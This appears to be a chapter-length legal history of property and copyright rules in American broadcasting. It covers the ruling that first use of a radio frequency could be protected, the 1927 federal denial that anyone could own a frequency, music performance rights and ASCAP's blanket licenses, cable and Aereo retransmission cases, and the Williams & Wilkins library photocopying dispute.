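The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, had more than 500,000 listeners, most of them in the city. It had broadcast on 302.8 meters since December 1925, and no other station in Illinois was close enough on the dial to interfere. In September 1926 the Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station moved to a frequency within 50 kilocycles of WGN's. According to Moultry's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune obtained a temporary restraining order from the Circuit Court of Cook County, which Oak Leaves asked the court to lift. The Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first and for a considerable time, that it had spent money on the station, and that the public knew WGN by its place on the dial, according to CaseBriefsCo's summary of the case.

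On November 17 the court kept the order in force. No statute gave the Tribune a right to its frequency, and no precedent dealt with radio, so the judge reasoned from older doctrines. The law already protected a trade name that customers had come to recognize, and in the dry western states the first person to draw water from a stream had a better claim to it than those who came later. The judge concluded that the first station to develop a frequency likewise had a right to it, which a court could protect by injunction. This property rule gave WGN the frequency free of charge.

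*Have Courts Right to Regulate Air?* (Pearson, 1923) described an earlier suit, which it called the first of its kind, in which an Illinois banker sought an injunction against a young amateur for spoiling his radio reception. After the WGN ruling, Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* reported that several decisions, some issued and some still expected, favored the station that had used a wavelength first. The magazine also noted that the Cook County court had limited jurisdiction, and no appellate court ever reviewed the ruling.

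### Use without ownership

President Calvin Coolidge asked Congress for a radio law on December 7, 1926, and a joint resolution took effect the next day. The resolution, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days until Congress passed a full statute. It also required anyone receiving or renewing a radio license of any kind to first sign a waiver giving up every claim against the federal government to a wavelength or to the ether. A station could therefore no longer rely on prior use of a wavelength, the basis of the Tribune's case, in a claim against the government. The waiver did not stop one station from suing another, but the government could still move the winning station to a different wavelength or take it off the air.

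The *United States Radio Act of 1927*, the permanent statute, became law on February 23. It provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof," and repeated the denial in several places. Applicants still had to sign the waiver. A broadcasting license lasted at most three years and gave the station no right to the frequency afterward, and the station could not transfer it without official consent. A new five-member Federal Radio Commission would grant licenses where "public convenience, interest, or necessity" would be served and, unlike Hoover, could refuse them.

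A broadcaster soon tested the waiver. The American Bond & Mortgage Company had run a station in the Chicago area since 1924. In 1928 the commission worked out a national plan that reserved 40 channels for powerful stations, eight for each of five regions. The commission gave the company's frequency, 1,190 kilocycles, to two stations in Texas and would not renew the company's license. The company argued that this took its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment.

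Wilkerson, who had ruled for Zenith three years earlier, heard the case. This time he ruled for the government and ordered the company off the air. He held that nobody can have a right to a particular frequency that overrides the government's power to regulate, and that the waiver had therefore taken nothing away. He also questioned whether broadcasters were owners at all, since their waves intrude on other people's property. He wrote that the listening public had a right to have the intruders arrive in good order "and not in a mob."

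The company had run its station legally for four years but received no compensation. The Causbys, whose farm lay under the bombers' glide path, received $1,435 and interest. The outcomes differed because the Causbys already owned their land, while the station's only claim came from using a frequency, which Congress had declared nobody could own.

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept both the waiver and the 1927 wording about use and ownership, the latter almost unchanged. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2014), Congress changed "ether" to "electromagnetic spectrum" in 1982, and since 1992 applicants have not had to sign a document to make the waiver. The waiver requirement is still law under the U.S. Code's *Waiver by license of claims to particular frequency or of electromagnetic spectrum*.

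For decades the government gave licenses away. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in 1994, mainly for mobile services. The winner buys a license, still subject to the waiver. Existing stations did not have to bid for their frequencies. In practice a license has become more like ownership, because holders can usually expect renewal and can sell their licenses with the FCC's approval. New Zealand went further in 1989 and created tradable rights to blocks of spectrum.

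### Whether Congress was needed

Frankfurter defended Congress's approach in the *NBC* opinion. Two networks were challenging FCC rules on their contracts with local stations, and they argued that the commission was only a traffic officer for the airwaves. The Court disagreed, reasoning that there is a "fixed natural limitation" on how many stations can operate without interference, so someone has to choose among the applicants. Frankfurter cited the confusion of 1926 as evidence. But because the case was about network contracts, neither side had much reason to ask whether private ownership could have ended the confusion.

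The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that scarcity does not explain why frequencies should be treated differently from other resources, because almost everything in an economy is scarce (summarized in Moss and Fein, *Radio Regulation Revisited*, 2003). The same piece of land cannot be used to grow wheat and park cars at the same time, so society gives somebody an exclusive right to the land and lets that person sell it. Frequencies could work in the same way, with the government selling them at the start. Coase wanted the most valuable total output from the spectrum, even if that meant accepting more interference than necessary, according to the Essential Scholars (2023) chapter on him. Communications experts mocked the idea of auctions, according to Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*,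 but governments eventually adopted it.

Coase thought lawmakers had reasoned badly. In 1990 the economist Thomas Hazlett argued in the same journal that they had known what they were doing. His main evidence was *Oak Leaves*, in which a court found a workable property right that Congress rejected within weeks. Hazlett also found Hoover's behavior suspicious. Hoover had wanted a law since the early 1920s, and he did not appeal *Zenith* or try very hard to organize voluntary cooperation. Letting the airwaves fall into chaos put pressure on Congress. In Hazlett's account, the law gave established broadcasters protection from newcomers and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium.

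The courts' solution had promise. The confusion came from a defect in the law, which required the Secretary to license everyone and gave no one the power to exclude, rather than from a "basic fact" about radio, as Frankfurter claimed. A Chicago judge stopped a local wave jumper about two months after the jump, and a few more such orders might have discouraged others. Even *Radio Regulation in the Great Game of Politics*, in the trade magazine Radio Broadcast, which expressed fear of inaction by Congress, said that radio could eventually recover from it.

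But *Oak Leaves* was an easy case, because both stations were in one city, under one court, and it was clear which had been there first. On most channels, several stations were already sharing time or limiting their broadcasts under assignments that Hoover had had no authority to make, and a judge would have had to decide which of them owned what. Interference also crossed state lines every night, so a station might have needed lawsuits in a dozen states. Hazlett's evidence about motive is also weaker than it looks. The House and Senate had each passed a radio bill by early July 1926, months before *Oak Leaves*, and *Zenith* was a criminal prosecution that ended in a finding for the defendants, which the government generally cannot appeal. The Radio Act came only three months after *Oak Leaves*, so nobody can know how far the courts would have got. They could probably have dealt with wave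 jumpers in a single city, but it is much less clear that they could have settled frequency rights nationwide.

Moss and Fein agree with Hazlett that lawmakers knew about the property option, but they think the motive was fear of monopoly. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that Americans would never let one group control broadcasting. Senator Clarence Dill wanted to prevent "private ownership of wave lengths." Newspapers could multiply without obvious limit, but good frequencies were few, and a rich company might buy them up and decide what the country heard about politics. The 1927 act gives this reading some support. It barred licenses to companies that a federal court had found guilty of monopolizing radio communication, and it allowed no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party. Hazlett could reply that politicians seldom admit to wanting power. Still, Coase's price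 system would not obviously prevent one company from being the highest bidder for every frequency. The FCC has since sold licenses at auction and separately limited how many stations one company may own.

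## Copyright in broadcasts: music on radio and programs on cable

Congress did not let radio stations own their frequencies, but it let them use them, and the stations filled most of their airtime with other people's songs. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers the exclusive right to perform their music "publicly for profit". The first commercial station opened eleven years later, and judges had to decide whether a singer in a closed studio was performing in public, and whether a broadcast was for profit when listeners paid nothing. The songwriters won. Forty years later, film and television producers made a similar claim against cable systems and lost twice in the Supreme Court. Congress then required cable systems to pay at a rate fixed by law.

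### Music with dinner

In 1910, composers had a right to payment from every dance hall and restaurant in the country that played their music, but no practical way to collect. In 1914 a group of composers and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to collect jointly. Its founders included the operetta composer Victor Herbert, and its lawyer was Nathan Burkan.

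Burkan soon took Herbert's own complaint to the Supreme Court. At Shanley's, a restaurant on Broadway, professional singers performed the title song of Herbert's *Sweethearts* while people ate. A companion case concerned a march that an orchestra played in the dining room of the Vanderbilt Hotel. The lower courts had held that the music was not for profit because neither place charged admission.

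The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Herbert v. Shanley Co.* (1917), in a short opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He reasoned that diners pay for the whole evening, even if the bill lists only food, and that performances without an admission charge could destroy the market the law had reserved for the composer. "If music did not pay it would be given up," he wrote. Whether it did pay was irrelevant, because the restaurant offered it for profit.

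### Free publicity

Radio raised the same question on a much larger scale. In the magazine Popular Radio, Mills (1922) asked on behalf of the music publishers whether singing over the radio was a public performance and, if it was for profit, who made the profit. Stations argued, plausibly, that they charged listeners nothing and that a song heard by thousands on the air would sell more sheet music.

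Station WOR in Newark, which belonged to the Bamberger department store, argued that its broadcast of "Mother Machree" was not for profit. Judge Lynch of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected this argument in *M. Witmark & Sons v. L. Bamberger & Co.* (1923). The store sold radio sets, charged the station's costs to its general business expenses, and opened and closed every program with the slogan "One of America's Great Stores". Lynch doubted that a charity would have advertised itself this way. He agreed that broadcasting a new song would probably increase its sales a great deal, but he held that the song's owner had the right to choose how to advertise it.

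Lynch's answer doesn't address the economics of the stations' claim. Free airplay may well have been worth more to some publishers than a fee, and some evidently thought so. The New York Clipper's *Classical Music Released Free to Broadcasting Stations* (1923) reported that several leading publishers of classical music had voted to let stations use their catalogs free for the time being, because they believed radio would soon find a way to pay. His ruling allowed them to do that and allowed the publisher of "Mother Machree" to refuse.

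Stations won the next case, *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co* (1924), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio. Powel Crosley's company made radio sets in Cincinnati and ran station WLW to advertise them. In October 1923 WLW broadcast a song called "Dreamy Melody", and the publisher sued. Judge Smith Hickenlooper, who later sat on the Swetland airport case, dismissed the suit. He thought that by a public performance Congress had meant one before people gathered in one place. A listener in Chicago, he observed, would be surprised to learn that he had attended a public performance in Cincinnati. Radio Digest's *Court Gives Right to Use Music Free* celebrated the ruling as a victory for broadcasters, and the yearbook of The Film Daily (1925) counted two decisions for the owners and one for the stations.

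The Sixth Circuit reversed Hickenlooper within a year, in *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co.* (1925). Judge Mack wrote that a performance is just as public when each listener hears it alone at home, since the artist is knowingly addressing a large, scattered audience. General commercial advantage, such as advertising the station owner's name, was enough to make it for profit. Mack knew that members of Congress had introduced bills to exempt broadcasters. He reasoned that until one passed, courts should not stretch an old statute to cover a new invention, but they should not read it so narrowly that people could use the invention to evade it.

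General Electric tried another defense after its station broadcast a hotel orchestra's unlicensed performance. It compared itself to someone who leaves a window open so that people in the street can hear. In *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. General Electric Co.* (1926), Judge Thacher of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the comparison because a broadcaster picks up every note, turns it into electrical energy and sends it out for hundreds of miles. He granted an injunction, the statutory minimum of $250 in damages and $1,000 for the publisher's lawyer. The injunction mattered more than the damages because a station that could not play current songs had little to offer its listeners.

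### The hotel's loudspeakers

ASCAP sued the La Salle Hotel in Kansas City, which had a master radio set wired to every public and private room, although one might think that only the broadcaster performs a song, not someone who switches on a receiver. A local station had repeatedly played a popular song without a license, and the hotel had passed it on to its guests. ASCAP had warned both the station and the hotel beforehand.

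In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for ASCAP against a hotel that played radio broadcasts for its guests. The hotel argued that a radio set is a kind of electrical ear trumpet that helps people hear a distant performance. Justice Louis Brandeis replied that radio waves make no sound, so the receiver has to produce the music afresh, much as a phonograph does from a record. A hotel that does this for its guests is in the same position as one that hires an orchestra. It did not matter that the hotel could not choose the songs or know in advance what the station would play.

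One broadcast could therefore produce several performances, and in principle several fees. But Brandeis wrote in a footnote that if the station had held a license, the law might have implied one for the hotel too. ASCAP did not enforce the ruling as widely as it could have. It sought licenses from hotels that operated like the La Salle, but not from bars and restaurants that simply kept a radio on for customers. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken* that a food shop did not perform songs by playing a licensed station's broadcasts.

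### One fee for the whole catalog

The station cases gave songwriters a property rule, meaning that a station needed permission to play a song and the song's owner could refuse. A station that plays hundreds of songs a week cannot negotiate with hundreds of owners, and many of the owners could not have afforded to monitor a single station. ASCAP solved both problems with a blanket license, which is one license covering the whole catalog of a body that represents many owners. The station pays a single fee, usually a percentage of its revenue, and may play anything in the catalog as often as it likes until the license expires.

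The fee does not depend on which songs the station plays, so ASCAP needs some other way to divide the money. It deducts its expenses and pays out the rest according to how often stations perform each work, with half of a song's share going to its writers and half to its publisher. For most of its history it could not count every play, so it monitored a sample of broadcasting hours and scaled up. If the sample covered one hour in a hundred and caught a song 30 times, ASCAP would credit the song with about 3,000 performances. It also gave some performances more weight; a singer's featured number earned more than a few bars behind dialogue. Sampling works tolerably well for hits, but a song that a few small stations play now and then may never turn up in the sample, and its writer then receives nothing for those plays.

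The blanket license saves an enormous amount of bargaining, but it also ends price competition among songs. A station that has one pays nothing extra to play another song, so it has no reason to prefer a cheaper one. The license also replaced many owners, each able to hold out, with a single seller, ASCAP. Because ASCAP controlled most of the popular music that Americans wanted to hear in the 1930s, no station could easily do without it.

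### The boycott and the decrees

ASCAP's contracts with the stations ran out at the end of 1940, and it proposed new terms that would have roughly doubled what radio paid. The broadcasters had expected this and in 1939 had set up a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which began signing writers and buying the rights to catalogs in 1940. BMI acquired a good deal of country, blues and Latin music, whose writers ASCAP had mostly ignored.

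On January 1, 1941, the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's music. They filled the time with BMI songs and tunes too old to be under copyright, so listeners heard a lot of Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", but they did not revolt. ASCAP held out until the autumn, then settled for lower rates than stations had paid before the dispute. A seller's power to refuse is worth less when buyers can build a substitute in a year, though it helped here that the buyers were a few large networks that could act together.

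Meanwhile the Justice Department had brought antitrust cases against ASCAP and BMI, and in early 1941 each accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. The decrees barred both organizations from charging similar users different prices. ASCAP's members kept the right to license their songs directly, and ASCAP had to offer broadcasters a license for individual programs as an alternative to the blanket license.

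A 1950 amendment to ASCAP's decree required ASCAP to license anyone who applied and added a way to set the price, which the 1941 decrees lacked. If the two sides cannot agree on a fee, a federal court in New York sets a reasonable one, and the applicant may play the music while the case goes on. BMI's decree gained a similar procedure only in 1994. The songwriter still owns the exclusive right that Holmes and Brandeis protected, but as long as a song stays in ASCAP's catalog, a station can use it by applying and paying. In effect, antitrust law replaced the property rule with a liability rule, while the copyright statute stayed the same.

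In the 2010s, large music publishers thought the internet radio service Pandora paid too little, and tried to withdraw their songs from ASCAP for digital services alone so that they could bargain with Pandora themselves. The courts held that ASCAP's decree did not allow this. A publisher could withdraw its songs entirely, but then ASCAP would no longer collect for it from any other user. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 that blanket licenses are not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because users could still go to the songwriters directly. A Justice Department review that ended in 2021 left the ASCAP and BMI decrees in place.

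Advocates of collective licenses for AI training data often cite ASCAP as their model. ASCAP had to win a series of court cases before radio stations had a reason to pay, and a federal judge then had to keep its prices within limits.

### The performers who get nothing

Every record contains two works, the song and the recorded performance of it, and they may have different owners. Otis Redding wrote "Respect", and Aretha Franklin made the famous recording. American radio stations that play her recording pay for the song, but they have never paid Franklin's heirs or her record company for the recording.

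The bandleader Fred Waring sued a Philadelphia station for playing records that he had marked as not licensed for broadcast, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled for him in *Waring v. WDAS Broadcasting Station, Inc.* (1937). Justice Stern wrote that no American or English court had faced the case's problems before. Waring's claim rested on state law because federal copyright did not cover recordings. In 1940 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim over the records of another bandleader, Paul Whiteman. Judge Learned Hand held that once the records had been sold, a station could play them.

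Congress first protected recordings in the early 1970s, but only against copying. It did not include a right over public performance then or in the 1976 act. In 1995 it added a right over digital audio transmissions, which does not cover ordinary broadcasts. A station that plays a record therefore owes the performer money for its online listeners but not for its over-the-air listeners. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026) reported settlements that set what commercial and public stations pay for webcasts, including simulcasts of their own programs, through 2030.

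Broadcasters defend the exemption by arguing that airplay is free publicity and sells records, an argument Judge Lynch rejected in 1923. It failed against songwriters but has succeeded against owners of recordings, mostly because of who had to persuade Congress. Songwriters already had a performance right when radio arrived, so the stations needed a new law, and their bills failed. Owners of recordings had no such right, so they need the new law, and Congress is sympathetic to stations because nearly every member has local broadcasters at home. The publicity argument has weakened, since a listener who likes a song on the radio today is more likely to stream it than to buy a record.

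The current proposal, the American Music Fairness Act, would make radio stations pay for the recordings they broadcast and let small stations pay a flat fee of no more than $500 a year. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers of Congress in early 2025, and neither had voted on it by the end of that year. More than 200 members of the House have backed a rival, nonbinding resolution against any new fee on local radio.

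### Antennas on a hill

Cable television began as a way to fix bad reception. The Fortnightly Corporation ran systems in Clarksburg and Fairmont, two West Virginia towns whose hills blocked most television signals. It put antennas on high ground, amplified the signals of five stations 52 to 82 miles away, and sent them by cable to customers who paid $3.75 to $5 a month. By 1960 about 13,000 of the two towns' 20,500 households had signed up. Fortnightly did not edit the programs or make any of its own, and it paid nothing for them.

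United Artists owned films that the five stations were broadcasting under license. Its licenses did not cover cable, and some expressly prohibited it. The company sued Fortnightly and won in both lower courts. The appeals court asked how much the cable system did to bring about the viewing, a test it took from the hotel loudspeaker case, and decided that Fortnightly did enough to infringe.

In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replaced the contribution test. If contribution were enough, he reasoned, a landlord who put up a shared antenna would infringe, and so would every manufacturer of television sets. He asked instead what function the system served, and divided those involved into two groups: "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." A family that built its own antenna on a hill and ran a wire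 to the house would be a viewer. Fortnightly's cable system did the same for many families, and Stewart did not think that doing it as a business changed the nature of the act. He confined the hotel ruling to its own facts.

The government's lawyers had proposed a compromise in which the Court would hold that cable systems perform the programs they carry, but would treat them as licensed wherever they carried a station within its normal range. Stewart answered that such a compromise was a job for Congress.

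Justice Abe Fortas, the only dissenter among the six justices who took part, agreed that Congress should solve the problem. He wrote that applying the ordinary tools of interpretation to cable was "like trying to repair a television set with a mallet". He therefore wanted to change the law as little as possible, and saw no way to distinguish a wired hotel from a wired town. He also thought Stewart's test was too vague. A television camera in a theater does the same job as a spectator's eye, so under the Court's reasoning it might not be performing either. Fortas seems to have had the better case on precedent, though the majority could reply that nobody had applied the hotel ruling beyond hotels for 35 years, and that extending it now would impose retroactive liability on an industry that had grown up without any.

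### Programs from 450 miles away

Cable systems soon did more than serve as better antennas. By the time the next case reached the Court, they were importing stations that no local antenna could have received, in one instance from more than 450 miles away. The system in Farmington, New Mexico, carried a Los Angeles station although 113 other stations were as close or closer. Some systems also made their own programs and sold advertising.

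CBS and other producers argued that this had turned cable operators into broadcasters. The appeals court accepted the claim for distant signals but not for local ones. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), Stewart, writing for six justices, rejected this distinction. He reasoned that distance did not change what the cable system did for its customers, and that choosing which stations to carry was much less creative than choosing programs.

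The producers had a serious economic argument, because they sold a program first to the networks and then, as reruns, to individual stations. A station would pay less for a program that a cable system had already brought into its town. Stewart replied that advertisers, not viewers, pay for television, so producers could charge more for a program that reached more homes. The appeals court had doubted that advertisers would pay for the extra viewers, because a car dealer in Los Angeles gains nothing from an audience in Farmington. Stewart conceded in a footnote that nobody had measured the effect, but said a measurement would have had very little bearing on the case, which depended on whether the systems "performed" the programs. Fair use, which requires a court to consider harm to the market, was not at issue.

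Justice Douglas, who had written the Causby opinion, dissented along with Chief Justice Burger and called the decision "an extraordinary excursion into the legislative field". Justice Blackmun would have kept the appeals court's distinction between local and distant signals. The majority thought its own ruling left the matter to Congress. Both sides had a point, since any ruling determined who would have to ask Congress for a change, and after 1974 that was the producers.

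### A price fixed by law

Congress had been trying to revise the copyright statute since 1955, and disagreement over cable was one of the things that delayed the revision. In 1967 the House struck a detailed cable provision from its bill, partly because members disagreed about which committee should handle it. The 1976 act reversed both Supreme Court rulings. It defined performance broadly enough to cover a cable system that retransmits a broadcast, and in section 111 it gave cable systems a compulsory license. Congress had created a compulsory license once before, in 1909, for piano rolls and records.

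Producers thus gained the right they had lost in court, but not the power to refuse permission. A cable operator may carry a broadcast without asking the program owners, as long as it reports what it carries and pays the royalty. Getting permission in advance for every film, ball game and song on every station would have been close to impossible, because the operator does not choose the programs and may not know what is coming.

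Every six months the system files a statement with the Copyright Office and pays a percentage of its gross receipts, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Statements of Account covering compulsory licenses for secondary transmissions by cable systems* defines as the full fees for any package that includes broadcast stations. The percentage depends on the system's size:

- Systems that take in $263,800 or less in the half-year pay a small amount under a simple formula.
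- Medium systems, which take in up to $527,600, pay 0.5 percent of the first $263,800 and 1 percent of the rest under the U.S. Code. A system with receipts of $400,000 would owe $2,681, however many distant stations it carried.
- Large systems pay according to the number of distant stations they carry.

Large cable systems pay royalties based on the number of "distant signal equivalents" they carry. An independent station from outside the area counts as one, and a network or educational station as a quarter, because systems owe royalties only on programs that the network does not supply nationally. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the 2005 rates were 1.013 percent of receipts for the first equivalent and 0.668 percent for each of the next three. A system with receipts of $10 million and three distant independent stations would have owed 2.349 percent, or $234,900. A system with no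 distant stations would still have owed the minimum of 1.013 percent. Congress raised the percentages slightly in 2010.

Some distant stations cost much more. The 1976 rates were based on the assumption that the FCC would keep limiting how many a system could import. When the FCC dropped those limits, the tribunal that then set the rates began a proceeding to adjust them, which ended in 1982, according to the Federal Register (1998). The Copyright Royalty Board's *Adjustment of Royalty Fee for Cable Compulsory License* still sets a rate of 3.75 percent for each equivalent that the old rules would not have allowed. In the example above, one more station of that kind would have cost $375,000, more than the other three together. A cable company today may have to consult FCC rules that were in force on June 24, 1981, to work out its bill.

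Such a formula is hard to keep up to date. For more than thirty years, cable systems had to pay on all their receipts even for distant stations that only some of their customers could watch, known in the industry as "phantom signals". The U.S. Copyright Office had long known of the problem, but Congress addressed it only in 2010. Rates come up for review every five years, and often little changes. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Adjustment of Cable Statutory License Royalty Rates* (2021) records that the cable industry and the copyright owners, among them ASCAP and BMI, agreed to leave the rates for 2020 to 2024 unchanged. In the docket for the next period, *Adjustment of Royalty Rates for Statutory Cable Retransmission License*, the Board's judges ordered the parties to begin negotiations in January 2026, a year after that period had started.

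Dividing the money takes even longer. In June 2024, the Copyright Royalty Judges published their division of the royalties for 2014 to 2017 among six groups, including sports leagues, commercial stations, public television and religious broadcasters. Proceedings over the 2023 royalties did not open until August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Cable TV Royalties* (2026). Owners are paid several years late, at a price that neither side could have negotiated on its own.

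In 1992 Congress required cable systems to get a television station's consent before carrying its signal, unless the station chooses guaranteed carriage without payment. The station holds this right even if it owns none of the programs. The fees that stations negotiate for consent now total far more than the copyright royalty, so cable systems pay both a negotiated price and a regulated one for the same broadcast.

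### Aereo's thousands of antennas

The 1976 settlement gave engineers a reason to look for a way around it. Aereo, a New York company that started in 2012, streamed broadcast programs to its customers without paying the programs' owners. It rented each customer an antenna about the size of a dime, on a board with thousands of others. When a customer chose a program, Aereo's equipment tuned that antenna to the station, saved a separate copy for that customer, and sent it over the internet a few seconds behind the broadcast.

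One good antenna could have served everybody, but the design made legal sense because the 2008 appeals court decision on television buffers had also held that a recording made for one subscriber and sent only to that subscriber was not a performance to the public. Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment and that the customer, by pressing the button, gave a private performance. The appeals court in New York agreed.

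In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion acknowledged that the words of the statute did not clearly settle who performs when a service supplies the machinery, so he relied on the statute's history. One of the main reasons for the 1976 act had been to overturn *Fortnightly*, and Aereo was doing what Fortnightly had done. The two services differed in equipment that customers never saw, and Breyer did not think Congress would have cared about those differences. He limited the ruling to services like Aereo's and said it did not decide how the law applied to cloud storage or other new technologies.

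Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three dissenters, complained that the majority had condemned Aereo for looking like a cable company. He argued that, under the ordinary rule, the person who chooses the content does the copying or performing, and a service that responds automatically to its users is liable, if at all, only for helping them. He suspected that Aereo had found a loophole, but thought closing it was up to Congress. His rule was clearer than Breyer's, but the majority worried that engineers could plan around it.

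Aereo lost because it resembled a cable system, so it asked to be treated as one and offered to pay the royalty under the section 111 license. The Copyright Office declined to process its filing because it had long held that the license did not cover retransmission over the internet, a view the appeals court in New York had also taken in 2012. In October 2014 a federal judge barred Aereo from streaming programs while they were still on the air, and the company filed for bankruptcy the following month.

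## Photocopying of journals and books, 1959 to 1996

The 1976 act made cable systems pay for the programs they carried, but it let libraries make many photocopies for free. Publishers and librarians had made an agreement on library copying in 1935, but it broke down once copying became cheap. The publishers lost the first major lawsuit. They then helped set up an organization to sell permission to photocopy, and the existence of that organization helped them win the next major lawsuit.

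### A copy instead of a loan

In the 1930s libraries usually copied pages with a Photostat machine, a large camera that photographed directly onto sensitized paper. The process was slow and expensive. Judge Philip Nichols, who remembered law practice in those years, put the price at about two dollars a page.

Book publishers could therefore be generous about copying. In 1935 their national association and a committee representing research libraries issued a joint statement that became known as the gentlemen's agreement. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973) reprints the text. A library could make one photographic copy of part of a book or periodical volume for a scholar who declared in writing that he wanted it for research, instead of lending him the volume or having him copy the passage by hand. The library could not make a profit, and it had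 to warn the scholar against misusing the copy. The two sides reasoned that students had always copied by hand and that a photograph only saved them the labor. They agreed that a copy should not take the place of buying the book.

The agreement never had the force of law, and apparently no journal publisher took part in it. Libraries relied on it anyway and read "part" of a periodical volume to include a whole article.

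In September 1959 the company that became Xerox introduced the 914, an office copier named for the largest sheet it could copy, 9 by 14 inches. It used ordinary paper, and anyone could work it. By October 1966 the federal government alone had about 55,000 copying machines of various makes. A government handbook published that month called copyright the most frequently violated law and warned that copying was beginning to hurt sales of magazines, textbooks and technical papers. Government lawyers would soon argue in court that copying did not hurt sales.

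### The medical libraries in Bethesda

Two federal libraries in Bethesda, Maryland, did a great deal of this copying. The library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) served more than 12,000 employees and had only one or two copies of most of its 3,000 journals. Any researcher there could have an article photocopied free and keep the copy. In 1970 the library filled 85,744 requests, totaling about 930,000 pages, and spent as much on photocopying as on buying journals.

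The National Library of Medicine, on the same campus, usually answered other libraries' requests to borrow articles by sending free photocopies that they could keep. It sent about 120,000 in 1968, and around 12 percent of its requests came from companies, mainly drug makers. Time magazine put the two libraries' combined output for 1970 at 2.2 million pages, which may be a little high, since the court's figures for that year imply about 1.9 million.

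Under their rules, both libraries made one copy per request, normally of no more than about 50 pages, and did not knowingly copy a whole issue. The National Library of Medicine also refused most outside requests for recent articles from 104 widely available journals. Its director had complained in 1957 that free photocopying had grown beyond reasonable bounds, after a study found that recent issues of 125 common journals could meet more than half of the requests. He thought printing should meet that demand instead.

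Williams & Wilkins, a family firm in Baltimore, published 37 medical journals. The four in the lawsuit had between 3,100 and 7,000 subscribers each. The firm asked the National Library of Medicine for a royalty of two cents a page. The library stopped copying the firm's journals for a month in 1967, then resumed and counted the pages it copied for 90 days. The royalty for that period would have been $250 to $300, which the library's director called surprisingly small. That is perhaps $1,200 a year, and the firm's taxable income was $589,000, so the dispute can hardly have been about the sum itself. Paying one publisher would have led to claims from hundreds of others, and keeping the accounts might have cost more than the royalties.

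The firm sued the United States in February 1968 over photocopies of eight articles. As in the Causbys' case, the Court of Claims could award money against the government but could not order it to stop.

The trial judge, James F. Davis, found for the publisher. He thought the libraries were running a reprint service that replaced subscriptions. He gave little weight to their limit of one copy per request, because they would copy the same article again for the next person who asked. He also explained that small journals were vulnerable because much of their cost was fixed. Preparing an issue for print made up 50 to 65 percent of the cost of publication, and that expense stayed the same however many people subscribed. Each lost subscriber therefore raised the cost for the rest, and higher prices led more of them to photocopy instead.

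He recommended a royalty and pointed to ASCAP as a model. Fewer than 1,000 publishers supplied everything that American libraries photocopied, and about 50 of them supplied 40 percent of it.

### Four judges to three

The full court reversed the trial judge in November 1973 by four votes to three. Judge Oscar Davis, who shared his surname, wrote the majority opinion.

Judge Davis's main reason was that the publisher had not proved any loss. Subscriptions to one of its four journals, *Medicine*, had risen from about 2,800 in 1959 to 5,400 in 1969, and the other three had also grown. The chairman of Williams & Wilkins based his claim of harm on "general business common sense" and on what he heard from subscribers and librarians, which Davis did not accept as proof. Davis doubted that researchers who lost their photocopies would subscribe to more journals. They might take notes, wait for the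 library's copy or read less, none of which would leave the publisher better off.

Everyone agreed that medical research would suffer if library photocopying stopped. Back issues and reprints were hard to get, and Williams & Wilkins itself did not try to keep old issues in stock. The publisher replied that it wanted to be paid for the copying, not to stop it. Davis answered that a court could not create a compulsory license under the 1909 act. It could only approve or condemn the copying, and if it condemned it, other publishers could seek injunctions against university and hospital libraries. He preferred to give science the benefit of the doubt until Congress acted, and hoped the ruling would be only a "holding operation".

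The trial judge had also counted the libraries' unpaid royalties as part of the publisher's loss. Davis rejected this in a footnote that lawyers still cite on what they now call the circularity problem. A publisher loses a royalty only if it had a right to charge one, and it has that right only if the copying is not a fair use. A court that counts the missing royalty as harm, and then uses that harm to decide that the copying is unfair, has already assumed that the copying is unfair.

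Chief Judge Wilson Cowen, dissenting, saw no difference between giving ten copies to one reader and giving one copy each to ten readers. He thought likely harm to the publisher's market was enough, and that the majority had granted libraries an exemption after saying only Congress should do so. Nichols, in a separate dissent, thought the majority had answered the wrong question, because nobody had asked the court to stop the copying. He pointed out that in later suits against private libraries, judges could refuse an injunction that would do too much damage. He predicted that librarians would conclude that a copyright owner "has no rights a library is bound to respect", and he compared the ruling to *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans.

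The dissenters had the better argument about payment. The court could award only money, and it had a rate and a page count to work from. A photocopied page cost NIH roughly nine cents, and two cents more would have been a noticeable expense but hardly a threat to medicine. The majority's worry about other libraries was reasonable, but it depended on future judges granting injunctions that most would probably have found absurd.

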